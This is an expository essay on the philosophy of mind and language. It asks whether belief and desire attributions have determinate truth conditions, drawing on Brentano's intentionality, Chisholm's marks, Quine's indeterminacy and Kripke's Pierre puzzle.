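# Whether Belief and Desire Attributions Have Determinate Truth Conditions: Quine, Brentano and the Intentional Stance

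## What do we claim when we say what someone believes or wants?

A propositional attitude is a state such as belief, desire, hope or fear, which speakers usually report with a verb and a that-clause, as in "Tom believes that it is raining" or "Ahmed hopes that his train is late". Some philosophers hold that objective facts about the person determine whether such a report is true. Others hold that two conflicting reports can sometimes fit all the facts equally well, so that nothing makes one right and the other wrong.

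People routinely explain behaviour by citing beliefs and desires. In an example from Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. The explanation needs both the belief and the desire. Similarly, someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and wants to stay dry. Behaviour is therefore evidence for a combination of beliefs and desires, never for one belief alone, and an interpreter who changes one of them can often still explain the behaviour by changing another.

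According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use "belief" for the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. The word therefore covers more than religious faith or tentative opinion, and most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as that we have heads or that there is a mug on the desk. What a person believes is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The attitude and the proposition can vary separately, since one person may fear what another hopes for. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that getting both right is important for AI systems, since it matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal.

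Beliefs and desires are also about things, a property philosophers call intentionality. It has little to do with doing something intentionally, since an intention is only one of the many states that have it, alongside beliefs, fears and loves. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that it distinguishes the mental from the physical. In 1911 he wrote that the thinker must exist while the object of the thought need not, and he wondered whether thinking of something was really a relation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates the problem with Cleopatra, who can kiss Caesar only if he exists, whereas a reader can love Anna Karenina even though she doesn't.

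### Truth conditions

A truth condition is what has to be the case for a sentence to be true. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), "Venus is red" is true just in case Venus is red. Strictly, the condition belongs to a sentence as someone uses it on an occasion. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if Jack likes chocolate and Jill doesn't, "I like chocolate" is true when Jack says it and false when Jill does.

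A belief report has one sentence inside another, and each has its own truth condition. In "Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist", the inner sentence is true if Jospin, a former French prime minister, is a Socialist. The whole report is true if Ava has that belief, whatever Jospin's politics. The first condition is easy to state, but it is much harder to say what must be true of Ava's behaviour, brain or history for the report to be true.

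Taking a belief report about Ava at face value means treating it like "Ava weighs sixty kilos". It is true if Ava is as it describes her and false if she isn't, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say. A philosopher can refuse to take belief reports this way and still make them, just as we all talk about the sun going down although few of us think the sun is what moves.

### Two inferences that fail

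The Roman orator Cicero is also known in English as Tully. Cicero denounced the conspirator Catiline, so Tully did too, because they are the same man. A place in a sentence is an extensional context if replacing a name there with another name for the same thing never changes the sentence's truth value. Most plain description is extensional. For example, if Ava kicked Jospin, and Jospin was prime minister, she kicked the prime minister.

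Belief reports behave differently. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a man called Tom who knows of the Cicero who gave the speeches and of the Tully who wrote *De Senectute*, and who takes them for two people. Ask Tom whether Cicero denounced Catiline and he says yes. Ask him about Tully and he says no, without hesitation. So it seems right to affirm the first of these reports and deny the second:

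1. Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline.
2. Tom believes that Tully denounced Catiline.

Only a name has changed, and both names refer to the same man. The place after "believes that" is therefore a non-extensional context, one where such a swap can change the truth value. (Many philosophers write "intensional", with an s, which is easily confused with "intentional".) The same problem arises with descriptions. Tom might believe that the dean is unmarried and that the chairman of the hospital board is married, not knowing that one person holds both posts.

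The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out two principles that support the verdicts on (1) and (2). A competent speaker who sincerely and reflectively accepts a sentence believes what it expresses, which gives us (1). A competent speaker who denies a sentence or withholds acceptance does not believe what it expresses, which rules out (2). Some philosophers accept the swap anyway. They hold that (2) is also true and only sounds false because it misleads us about how Tom thinks of the man. This is a minority view, and it implies that Tom believes something he rejects outright.

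Quine allowed that "believes" has a second use, on which replacing one name with another for the same person preserves truth. A historian who knows that Tully was Cicero may say that Tom believes Tully to have denounced Catiline, whatever name Tom would use. On this use, Tom believes that Tully did it and also believes that Tully didn't. Quine found that odd but acceptable, though he gave a short argument that reading *every* belief report this way would be intolerable.

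For any sentence p, let δp be the number 1 if p is true and 0 if p is false. Suppose Tom is enough of a logician to believe "δp = 1" exactly when he believes p. He believes that Cicero denounced Catiline, so he believes that δ(Cicero denounced Catiline) = 1. Since it is also true that whales are mammals, "δ(Cicero denounced Catiline)" and "δ(whales are mammals)" both name the number 1. If we may always swap names of the same thing, Tom believes that δ(whales are mammals) = 1, and hence that whales are mammals, even if he has never heard of a whale. By the same argument, he believes every other truth. He also falsely believes that Tully did not denounce Catiline, and the δ of that sentence is 0, like the δ of every other falsehood, so swapping names would make him believe every falsehood too.

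So at least some of the time the words after "believes that" have to resist swapping.

The other inference that fails is the inference to existence. From "Cicero denounced Catiline" it follows that Cicero existed and that someone denounced Catiline. From "Mia believes that Santa Claus is coming tonight" it does not follow that Santa Claus exists, or that there is anyone whom Mia believes to be coming. Desire works the same way. A man can hunt unicorns though none exist, and a woman can want a sloop without wanting any particular sloop. The inference can fail even when suitable objects do exist. "I believe that someone is a spy" may mean only that I think there are spies, and it does not follow that there is a particular person whom I believe to be a spy.

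The two failures are connected. Suppose we say that there is someone whom Tom believes to have denounced Catiline. That person is Cicero, also called Tully. But if we read "believes" so that (1) is true and (2) is false, whether Tom has the belief depends on which name we use, and the word "someone" doesn't supply one. The claim makes sense only if we switch to the historian's use, where names don't matter.

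Whether a belief report is true therefore depends both on which objects the belief is about and on how the reporter's words pick them out. By contrast, "Ava weighs sixty kilos", if true, stays true however we refer to Ava.

### Four ways of lacking a clear verdict

Sometimes we ask whether a report is true and get no clear yes or no. This can happen for at least four reasons.

We may not know what someone believes. A Muscovite in 1937 thinks that Stalin's purges are wrong and tells nobody. His neighbours cannot say what he believes, but he still believes it, and he may say so to himself every night.

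Whether such a report is true may depend on context. In Quine's example, a commissioner is looking for the chairman of the hospital board. Unknown to him, the chairman is also the dean, whom he has been avoiding for weeks. He is looking for the dean if we want to know whose door he will knock on, but not if we want to know what he has in mind. Once it is clear which question we are asking, the answer is clear too. Some philosophers build this dependence on context into the meaning of belief reports generally. Mark Crimmins and John Perry argued in 1989 that a report refers tacitly to a way of thinking of the object, and that the conversation determines which way. On their account, (1) and (2) can differ in truth value even though Tom's belief concerns the same man in both.

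Some cases of belief may be borderline. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she understands what doctors are, and at some point she half believes it. Adults can be in between as well. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, but who is more surprised by a good essay when its author is black, and whose grading shows the same bias. Schwitzgebel thinks it is wrong to say simply that she believes the races are equally intelligent, or simply that she doesn't. On his account, to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions to act, judge and feel, and Juliet has some of them and lacks others. Asking whether she believes it is like asking whether a man of five foot eleven is tall. A simple answer may still do for some purposes, such as "yes" if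 we want to know which side she will take in a debate, or "no" if one black student is advising another about her course. Other philosophers do give Juliet a definite belief. Some go by what she judges and some by how she acts, while others think she switches between the two beliefs or holds both at once. Despite this disagreement about Juliet, the child's case is hard to explain away, because children come to understand what a doctor is by degrees.

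Finally, there may be no fact that settles the matter. Two interpreters of an unknown language credit a speaker with different beliefs, one about a rabbit and the other about a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the speaker says or would say fits both. In Juliet's case our ordinary standards give no definite answer, but here each interpreter has one, and the two answers conflict.

Quine made this fourth claim about translation, and whether it also holds for beliefs is a further question. He meant that there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about", which goes further than saying we can never be sure which translation is right. He thought the claim so easy to misread that he listed seven causes of missing the point.

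When the evidence leaves open what someone believes or wants, an interpreter may be unable to tell whether the answer is unknown or there is no fact of the matter. A choice between accounts is underdetermined when the available evidence does not settle which is right, though one of them may be, and indeterminate when no fact settles it. In *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, A. W. Moore applies these terms to two accounts that contradict each other but are compatible with all the same possible evidence. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if there is no such fact.

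Quine's standard case of the first kind comes from natural science. Two theories may give the universe different geometries and make up the difference by having bodies shrink or stretch as they move, so that no measurement could tell the theories apart. Quine still held that one could be right and the other wrong, because they differ about what is physically going on. But two accounts of what a language's words refer to can conflict without differing about the state of any particle, in the speaker or around him.

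This suggests a test for belief reports, which is whether all the physical facts about a person, say Tom, fix what he believes. If they do, our present uncertainties are only underdetermination, and a better science could in principle remove them. If the facts fit two conflicting sets of beliefs equally well, what Tom believes is indeterminate, and no further research would help. The test assumes, as Quine does, that all facts are physical facts. Anyone who thinks there are further facts about minds will want those included before drawing a conclusion.

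All sides can accept that ignorance, context and borderline cases leave many belief reports unsettled. They disagree about how far indeterminacy extends. It might affect no beliefs at all, only those of strangers who speak unfamiliar languages, or even Sydney's belief about the beer.

Realists hold that what a person believes is an objective fact, which interpreters may or may not discover. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a person has a belief if a good interpretation of that person includes it. Davidson and Dennett both accept that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes be equally good. Eliminativists hold that a correct account of the world contains no beliefs or desires, just as modern chemistry contains no phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. Quine is often placed near the eliminativists, though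 he never stopped using the word "believes".

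## What did Brentano say about the mind, and how did it become a claim about sentences?

The German philosopher Franz Brentano wanted psychology to be a science of its own, with mental phenomena as its subject. By a phenomenon he meant anything that appears in consciousness, and he divided phenomena into mental and physical ones. *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) first explains the difference with examples. Hearing a chord is a mental phenomenon, and so is every judgement, doubt, hope, fear and desire. The chord itself is a physical phenomenon, like a colour, a smell or a landscape that someone sees.

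Philip Bartok, in a chapter of Forrai and Kampis's *Intentionality Past and Future* (2005), points out that both of Brentano's classes lie within conscious experience. The division is therefore different from the usual one between the mind and the material world. The landscape on Brentano's list is the one that appears to me, regardless of what is actually outside my window.

Brentano gave six criteria for telling mental from physical phenomena. The most famous is that every mental phenomenon has an object and no physical phenomenon does. If I hear, I hear something, and if I desire, I desire something. The chord I hear, which is a physical phenomenon, has no object.

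Brentano sorted mental phenomena into three kinds. In a presentation, a person merely has something in mind. In a judgement, the person also accepts or rejects it, and beliefs belong to this kind. The third kind, which he called love and hate, includes emotions, desires and acts of will. Judging and desiring both require presentation, since nobody can believe in or want a thing without having it in mind. Later philosophers would say that a person who judges accepts a proposition, but Brentano held that the person accepts an object, so someone who believes that there are tigers accepts tigers.

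Unlike belief and desire, pain is a hard case for the claim that every mental phenomenon has an object. Someone who burns a hand may feel no warmth, only pain, and the pain doesn't seem to be about anything. Brentano replied that we always feel a pain somewhere, and that we should distinguish the quality we sense from our suffering over it, as we distinguish a shrill sound from our dislike of it. This distinction is less convincing for pain than for sound, because it is hard to imagine the burning quality without the hurt.

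### Inner perception and a science of the mind

Brentano also held that we perceive our own mental phenomena with certainty. When I hear a chord, I am aware of the chord and also, in passing, of hearing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano*, he regarded this as a single act with two objects, the chord and the hearing. He called the awareness of the hearing inner perception, and since he believed that every mental act includes it, he denied that there are unconscious mental acts.

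The certainty of inner perception has limits. A man who tries to study his anger while he is angry finds the anger fading, so a psychologist has to describe it from memory, which is fallible. We know other people's mental lives only indirectly, from what they do and what they tell us. Inner perception reveals mental acts as they occur, whereas a belief in the everyday sense can last for years. Sydney may be certain through inner perception that she is now judging that there is beer in the fridge, but she can't learn from it what she believes about things she isn't thinking of.

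Still, on Brentano's view there is a fact about what Sydney is judging, and she is aware of it whether or not anyone could work it out from her behaviour.

This is also why he thought that judging and desiring needed their own science. Physicists study light, sound and heat, which Brentano took to be mere signs of an underlying reality that we never experience as it is in itself, whereas he thought mental phenomena really are as they appear in inner perception. He divided psychology into descriptive psychology, which works from the first-person point of view to classify mental phenomena and work out how their parts fit together, and genetic psychology, which looks for their causes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano, Franz Clemens (1838–1917)* (1998) concludes from the claim about objects that psychology "cannot be reduced to or replaced by a physical science". But Brentano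 wasn't taking part in the modern argument over whether everything is physical, and Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, complains that analytic philosophers have read that argument into his work.

### Intentional inexistence

Brentano called having an object "intentional inexistence", a phrase he took from medieval philosophy. The "in" means "within", so the phrase means that the object exists in the mental act. Readers often misread "inexistence" as non-existence, as if his point were that we can think about unicorns.

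Scholars disagree about how literally to take this. Crane takes it literally. He argues that in 1874 Brentano thought science could study only appearances, and that appearances exist only in the mind, so it made no difference whether someone was thinking about a unicorn or a horse. Crane calls this outlook "methodological phenomenalism". Seron (2012) finds the label misleading and suggests that Brentano developed his theory of intentionality as a criticism of phenomenalism. Other scholars, relying on further texts from the same period, think that Brentano distinguished the object of a thought from a correlate that exists only in the thinking, and that the object itself need not depend on anyone's thinking of it.

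On the literal reading, the object of my thought about Paris is part of my own thinking, so I am not thinking about the city, and you and I can never think about the same thing. Brentano later protested that he had never meant this. He wrote that it would be absurd to say that a man promises to marry a being of thought and keeps his promise by marrying a real person. Crane believes that Brentano had changed his mind, and the preface to the 1911 edition supports Crane. In it, Brentano listed as an innovation his view that mental reference can only have a thing as its object, and said that he no longer thought otherwise.

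Brentano's later view is called reism, from the Latin for "thing". It holds that only individual things exist, so there are no propositions and no unicorns that exist merely in thought. To say that a centaur exists "as an object" is a loose way of saying that somebody is thinking of one. When Mia believes that Santa Claus is coming tonight, only Mia has to exist. This removes the puzzling inner object, but it doesn't explain why her thought is about Santa Claus rather than the Tooth Fairy. Brentano called thinking of something "quasi-relational", but Crane and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agree that the new term restates the problem without solving it.

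### Chisholm's three marks

In the 1950s the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned the doctrine into a claim about language. Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), was careful to call it "a thesis resembling that of Brentano". He proposed three marks, any one of which makes a simple sentence intentional:

1. *Existence.* The sentence uses a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that there is, or that there isn't, anything it applies to. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" is an example. "Diogenes sits in his tub" isn't, because it implies that there is a tub.
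2. *Truth.* The sentence contains a clause, and we can't infer from the sentence, or from its denial, whether that clause is true. "James believes there are tigers in India" has this mark.
3. *Swapping.* The sentence contains a non-extensional context, like the reports about Tom and Cicero. In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command. He was the man who would succeed Truman, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

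Chisholm mentions the denial because, without this condition, every statement of ability would have the truth mark. "He is able to visit India" doesn't imply that he will go, but "He is not able to visit India" implies that he won't. Chisholm needed the swapping mark for statements about knowledge. "James knows there are tigers in India" lacks the truth mark because it implies that there are tigers there.

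According to his thesis, we can describe everything that isn't psychological without using intentional sentences. But to describe believing, wanting and the like, we must use either intentional sentences or special terms that we don't need for describing anything else.

Chisholm knew that people use intentional sentences about machines, as in "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12", but he held that we can always replace them. We lose nothing if we say only that the register will produce a slip marked 12 when you press the keys for 7 and 5. His clause about special terms covers attempts to avoid intentional sentences about people by coining new terms. For example, we could say "His perceptual environment is deer-inclusive" about a man who takes something to be a deer. This sentence has none of the three marks, but it uses a term, "deer-inclusive", that nobody needs to describe rocks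 or the weather.

Bartok traces the usual picture of Brentano among analytic philosophers to Chisholm, which helps explain why both claims are called "Brentano's thesis", though they are distinct. Brentano relied on inner perception to describe what appears in consciousness, while Chisholm asked which words we can do without and cited failed attempts to replace them as evidence. A philosopher can accept that every mental state has an object and still expect science to explain in physical terms how it comes to have one. Simpson points out in *Brentano y Quine* that Quine instead took up Chisholm's version, agreed that nobody can explain the intentional vocabulary in other terms, and concluded that it has no place in a description of reality.

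### Trying to do without "believes"

One way to refute Chisholm would be to define belief by what people say. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer had suggested that a man who believes there are unicorns is, among other things, disposed to utter sentences containing words that refer to unicorns. But "refers to unicorns" is also intentional, since a word can refer to unicorns whether or not there are any. So anyone trying to refute Chisholm this way would also have to define reference in terms of behaviour.

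Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, tried to do this by proposing, roughly, that a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Chisholm imagines Karl, a German speaker who sees a fox, takes it for a dog and says "Hund". By Carnap's definition the fox meets the condition for "Hund", which is wrong, because "Hund" means dog. Counting only what Karl applies the word to more often than not doesn't solve the problem, because if this is the only fox he has ever come across, his word "Fuchs" (fox) won't be true of it. The obvious fix is to refer to the condition Karl *believes* the thing meets. That may be a good account of meaning, but we can't then use meaning to define belief. Carnap later conceded that "designates" should be defined in terms of "believes".

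Chisholm thought expectation offered the best hope of proving him wrong, since even a dog seems to expect food when the bell rings. He considered this definition: a person expects an event if he is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if the event happened, or disrupted if and only if it did not. Fulfilment could be what psychologists call reinforcement, and disruption could be surprise or shock. If physiologists could identify these states, we would have defined expectation without mentioning anything intentional.

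Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. He might meet her but take her for somebody else, so that the event happens but nothing in him is fulfilled. Or he might meet a stranger and take her for his aunt. To exclude these cases, we have to add that he takes the woman he meets to be his aunt, and that is already a kind of belief.

The definition still fails. Jones may be at the railway station but think it is the bus terminal, and then meeting his aunt there will surprise him, so the definition must mention where he believes he is. If he doesn't much care about his aunt and stays only a minute, he may feel neither satisfaction nor surprise whatever happens. We could require that he is looking for her, but looking for someone is a matter of wanting to find them. Even then, he may be busy with something he wants more, so we have to mention his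 other desires too. We have now used belief and desire several times to define a simple expectation.

R. B. Braithwaite, a British philosopher of science, had offered a more direct definition of belief in 1946. Roughly, a man believes something if he acts in a way that would tend to satisfy his "springs of action" if it were true, and would not if it were false. These springs of action are desires, which would need a behavioural definition of their own. The definition also gives wrong answers. Some people who went over Niagara Falls wanted to survive and correctly believed that the water at the bottom was deep, but going over the falls was still not a good way to survive. Chisholm collected more objections of this sort in "Sentences about Believing" (1955–56).

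These failures don't prove that a definition is impossible. Chisholm allowed that reinforcement and frustration might be enough to describe some simple expectations in infants and animals, and that someone might one day build a definition of belief from these. He claimed only that his thesis stands until somebody does. But the failures have a systematic cause. As the umbrella example showed, a belief leads to behaviour only together with desires and other beliefs, so anyone who tries to define beliefs one at a time will have to mention other mental states in each definition. Functionalists later tried to avoid this problem by defining all of a person's mental states at once, through their causal relations to one another and to behaviour.

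Belief reports could have determinate truth conditions even if every such attempt fails. Nobody can define "chair" in the vocabulary of physics, but the sentence "There is a chair in the room" can still be true.

### Do the marks pick out the mental?

Statements about necessity are the best-known counterexamples to the marks. Necessarily, eight is greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets. But it isn't necessary that the number of planets is greater than seven, since there might have been only six. "Necessarily, eight is greater than seven" therefore has the swapping mark, even though it isn't about anyone's mind.

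We can't solve this by dropping the swapping mark, because we need it to identify sentences about knowledge. The truth mark also picks out some sentences that aren't about the mind. For example, "There is a fifty per cent chance that this atom will decay within the hour" implies neither that the atom will decay nor that it won't, and the same is true of its denial.

Chisholm could reply that he claimed only that we don't *need* intentional sentences to describe anything other than minds, not that such sentences are always about minds. Perhaps a physicist can replace talk of chances with talk about how often atoms of a given kind decay. Quine thought science could manage without "necessarily". Anyone who thinks laws of nature describe what must happen will disagree, and will have to reject the first half of the thesis or make an exception to it. Chisholm had already considered one exception,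 for comparisons such as "Some lizards look like dragons".

Some reports about minds also have none of the marks. If Mia sees her aunt, she has an aunt. If her aunt is the stationmaster, Mia sees the stationmaster, whether she realises it or not. "Mia sees her aunt" therefore supports the same inferences as "Mia kicks her aunt", although seeing is one of Brentano's own examples of a mental phenomenon. "Ava is in pain" has none of the marks either. Chisholm's remarks about special terms cover these cases, provided we don't need "sees" or "pain" to describe anything that isn't psychological.

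The marks are thus a poor test of whether a sentence is about a mind. The thesis survives, but its truth now depends on whether we could do without the psychological words, which we can't settle by logic alone.

### Does thought or language come first?

If we can explain belief only with words like "refers", and reference only with words like "believes", we might wonder which depends on the other. Chisholm discussed this with the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in letters they published in 1958.

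Chisholm held that language gets its intentionality from thought. In a passage that Rosenthal (2025) quotes in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, Chisholm wrote that thoughts "would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities", and that without thoughts nothing would be intentional. He kept this view later in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, where he explains that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses in so far as people use it to express thoughts about horses.

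Sellars agreed that thoughts cause speech and that there could be no meaningful speech without them, but he denied that we have to understand thought before we can understand speech. According to Rosenthal, Sellars was drawing on Aristotle's distinction between how things are in themselves and how we come to know them.

To show how this could work, Sellars imagined ancestors of ours who have thoughts and express them but don't know that they do. They understand one another's remarks by how these connect with other remarks, with behaviour and with what is going on around them. To explain why people speak, they suppose that something inside the speaker causes it. They can describe this inner state only by the speech it causes, so whatever leads a person to say that it is raining is an "it's raining" state, or the thought that it is raining. Desires are the states that lead people to say "Let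 it be so" and also to bring the thing about. On this account, our ancestors arrive at beliefs and desires as a theory, without inner perception.

Brentano would have objected that we know our thoughts by having them. Rosenthal, who defends Sellars, answers that a person can be aware of a thought *as* a thought that it is raining only if she already has the concept of such a thought, and that being conscious doesn't give her that concept. He also denies that her consciousness is the final authority on what she is thinking, because other people can investigate it. That counts against the certainty Brentano claimed for this kind of knowledge, but it leaves open whether there is a fact about what she is thinking.

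For Chisholm, Karl's word "Hund" means dog, even when he applies it to the fox, because he uses it to express thoughts about dogs. A follower of Sellars could point instead to everything Karl does with the word. He takes it back when he gets a better look at the fox, for example, and he says that a Hund barks. One mistake hardly changes this pattern of use, so we may be able to say what Karl means without first saying what he believes. This works only if the pattern fits one interpretation of "Hund" better than all its rivals, and Quine came to doubt that it does.

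## Why did Quine think belief reports lack a fixed standard of truth?

Quine had two reasons for doubting that belief reports have a fixed standard of truth. The first comes from translating foreign languages, where two interpreters may disagree over whether a speaker means rabbits or stages of rabbits. The second applies even among people who share a language, and it starts from how we report somebody's words.

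Suppose Ava phones and says, "I'll be there by six unless the trains are bad again." We could quote her exact words. Quine compares this to reporting a bird call, since we record a physical event and leave the listener to interpret it. More often we forget the exact words and say, "Ava said she'd be here by six." That is true enough if we want to know when to start cooking, but not if we are arguing later about whether she broke a promise, because it leaves out her condition about the trains.

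Quine thought no general rule settles how far an indirect report may depart from the speaker's words. The limit depends on our purpose in reporting the remark, because a true report has to keep the features that matter for that purpose. The same report can therefore be true on one occasion and false on another, even after we replace words like "she" and "here" with names and places. Quine compared this to the way the truth of a sentence containing "I" or "now" depends on who says it and when, though he thought purpose had a milder effect.

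### Reporting as acting

Quine thought an indirect report was a kind of performance. The reporter imagines Ava's state of mind from her remarks and other signs, then says what would come naturally to the reporter in that state. Quine calls this "an essentially dramatic act". We can judge it as more or less faithful, but he thought we couldn't hope for a strict standard even of faithfulness. In his later book *Pursuit of Truth* (1992) he preferred to speak of empathy. For example, if someone complains about the commissioner, whether I may report him as complaining about "that scoundrel" depends on what he thinks of the commissioner, whatever the commissioner is really like.

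A report of what someone said can at least be checked against an utterance, but a report of what someone believes usually can't. When a man on a station platform paces, looks at the clock and peers along the track, we put ourselves in his place, find that we would say "The train is late", and credit him with thinking so. We do the same for creatures that can't talk. When we say that a mouse is afraid of being caught, we put its fear into an English sentence that no mouse could understand. Quine saw nothing wrong with that in itself, and in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) he likened it to describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise.

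If I imagine being the mouse, it's unclear how much of my own perspective to keep, such as my knowledge that cats are mammals or that this one belongs to the neighbours. Usually it doesn't matter, but there is no general rule for deciding. Quine concluded that there is often "just no saying" whether a belief report is true or false, even if we know everything about its circumstances and why somebody made it. This is much stronger than the claim that truth varies with purpose, because it leaves some reports undecided even after we have specified the purpose.

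Quine did make an exception for reports tied closely to observation. Each sentence has what he called a stimulus meaning, roughly the sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it. We can explain "He believes there is a rabbit there" by saying that the believer has just had a stimulation of the kind that would prompt us to assent to "There's a rabbit", and that he knows how to use a sentence with the same stimulus meaning for him. Liars cause some difficulty, but Quine assumed that undetected lies are rare.

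Karl, who mistook a fox for a dog and said "Hund", causes no difficulty here. Quine matches sentences by what reaches the senses, so it doesn't matter what the animal was, and an English speaker with the same view of the fox would have said "dog". Even "The dog believes there is a rabbit there" makes sense on this approach if we drop the requirement about sentences and require only that the dog can tell rabbits from other things.

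The method works less well the less observation settles whether people assent. It is adequate for beliefs about rabbits and rain but not much use for beliefs about free will. Quine suggested that we are so confident about belief reports in general partly because a large share of them are empirical.

### Does the acting matter?

An element of performance may not make a report any less factual. Fodor and Lepore discuss a simple version of the view in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* On this version, when Smith says "John believes that it's raining", Smith means that John is in the state that would normally cause Smith to say that it's raining. This makes the report relative to Smith, but John either is in such a state or he isn't, and if he is, what Smith says is simply true.

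One could reply that no fact settles whether John's state is of the same kind as Smith's. But Fodor and Lepore point out that this reply already assumes that belief is a matter of interpretation, so the appeal to acting doesn't explain why it is. I think they are right about the simple version of the argument, but Quine's argument depends mainly on an additional reason, that we count two states as the same for some purposes and different for others.

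Fodor and Lepore also object that the simple version ties what a person can believe to what the reporter can say. A three-year-old hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction and realises that his father has beliefs about it that the child couldn't put into words. The child is surely right, but on this account he contradicts himself, because he would be saying that his father is in a state that would normally make the child say something the child can't say.

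To avoid the contradiction, Quine was prepared to stop caring whether sentences like "Paul believes something that Elmer does not" are true, because he thought we learn little from them until somebody adds what the belief is. That seems too dismissive, since the child has learned something about his father, even if he won't know the details for some years.

### Ralph and Ortcutt

Quine's best-known example of a belief that is hard to report comes from *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he thinks the man is a spy. He also slightly knows a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Ralph doesn't know that both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt, so it is hard to say whether he believes that Ortcutt is a spy.

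Ralph will tell you in all sincerity that Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy. If we say that he believes Ortcutt is one, we credit him with believing the very thing he denies. We could instead go by his descriptions and say that he believes the man in the brown hat is a spy but does not believe that the man at the beach is. These two reports are compatible, but only because we have stopped treating either of them as relating Ralph to Ortcutt. That makes it hard to explain the difference between two other statements:

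1. There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy: ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy).
2. Ralph believes that there are spies: Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy).

The symbol "∃x" means "there is something, x, such that". Unlike (2), statement (1) requires Ralph to have a suspect. But the formula in (1) has the same problem as "someone whom Tom believes to have denounced Catiline", because "x" doesn't describe the man at all.

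Quine's solution was to recognise a second form of belief report. "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" relates Ralph to a proposition, while "Ralph believes *being a spy* of Ortcutt" relates him to a man and an attribute. The second form is the historian's use of "believes", on which it doesn't matter how we refer to Ortcutt. We can then rewrite (1) as ∃x (Ralph believes *being a spy* of x). It follows that Ralph believes *being a spy* of Ortcutt and believes *not being a spy* of him. Quine denied that Ralph therefore contradicts himself, because we needn't infer that he believes *being a spy and not being a spy* of anyone.

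In 1956 Quine thought we could generally infer a report of the second form from one of the first. If Ralph believes that the man at the beach is not a spy, then he believes *not being a spy* of that man. This inference is too permissive. Suppose Ralph thinks that there are spies and that no two of them are exactly the same height. He will then believe that the shortest spy is a spy, and if there is a shortest spy, we would have to conclude that Ralph suspects someone in particular. To rule this out we need a further condition, perhaps that Ralph has met the person or could pick him out, and how much we require seems to vary with our reasons for asking.

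By the time of *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine had given up on the second form. He could think of "no adequate guidelines" for it, and he now found it impossible, or at best unfair to Ralph, to say that Ralph both suspects Ortcutt and thinks him innocent. To find out what such a report means, we would have to question Ralph and list what he believes about the man in the hat, the man at the beach and so on. Quine had no similar complaint about the items on that list. His later doubts are narrower than those of 1960 and apply mainly to reports that connect a believer's thoughts to particular things in the world.

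### Kripke's Pierre

Ralph's and Tom's cases both depend on swapping one name or description for another. The American logician Saul Kripke, in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979), raised a similar problem without swapping any names. Pierre lives in France and speaks only French. He has heard about London, which he calls "Londres", and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, where he learns English from his neighbours without using a dictionary. He now says "London is not pretty". He still stands by what he said in French, because he assumes the two names belong to different cities.

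Kripke uses two principles to ask whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. The first, which he calls disquotation, is the rule we used for Tom, that a speaker believes what he sincerely accepts. The second is that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Because Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie", we infer, in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie", and we translate that as "Pierre believes that London is pretty". From what he says in English, we infer that he believes London is not pretty.

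Kripke considers four ways of describing Pierre and finds something wrong with each:

- *We go by his English only.* Then Pierre no longer believes that London is pretty. But he did believe it in France, and he hasn't changed his mind about anything.
- *We go by his French only.* Then he doesn't believe that London is ugly, though his neighbours, who say the same things, do. Suppose an electric shock wiped out all his memories of French and France. He would be just like his neighbours, so we would have to say that the shock had given him a new belief.
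- *We go by neither.* This has both of the problems above.
- *We go by both.* Then his beliefs contradict each other. But Pierre may be a leading logician, and no amount of logic would reveal the mistake to him. He lacks a piece of information about geography.

The problem is worse if Pierre merely withholds assent from "London is pretty". If we also infer, as we did with Tom, that a speaker lacks a belief he won't assent to, we have to say that Pierre both believes and doesn't believe that London is pretty, so now we are contradicting ourselves.

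Kripke also gives a version of the puzzle in one language, so it doesn't depend on translating "Londres" as "London". Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and agrees that Paderewski had musical talent. In other company he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski, not realizing that this is the same man. Since he doubts that politicians can play, he says that Paderewski had no musical talent. McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, argues that similar puzzles arise about what people want and intend, and that they don't depend on names. Pierre could have formed his conflicting opinions without using names, by visiting two parts of the city.

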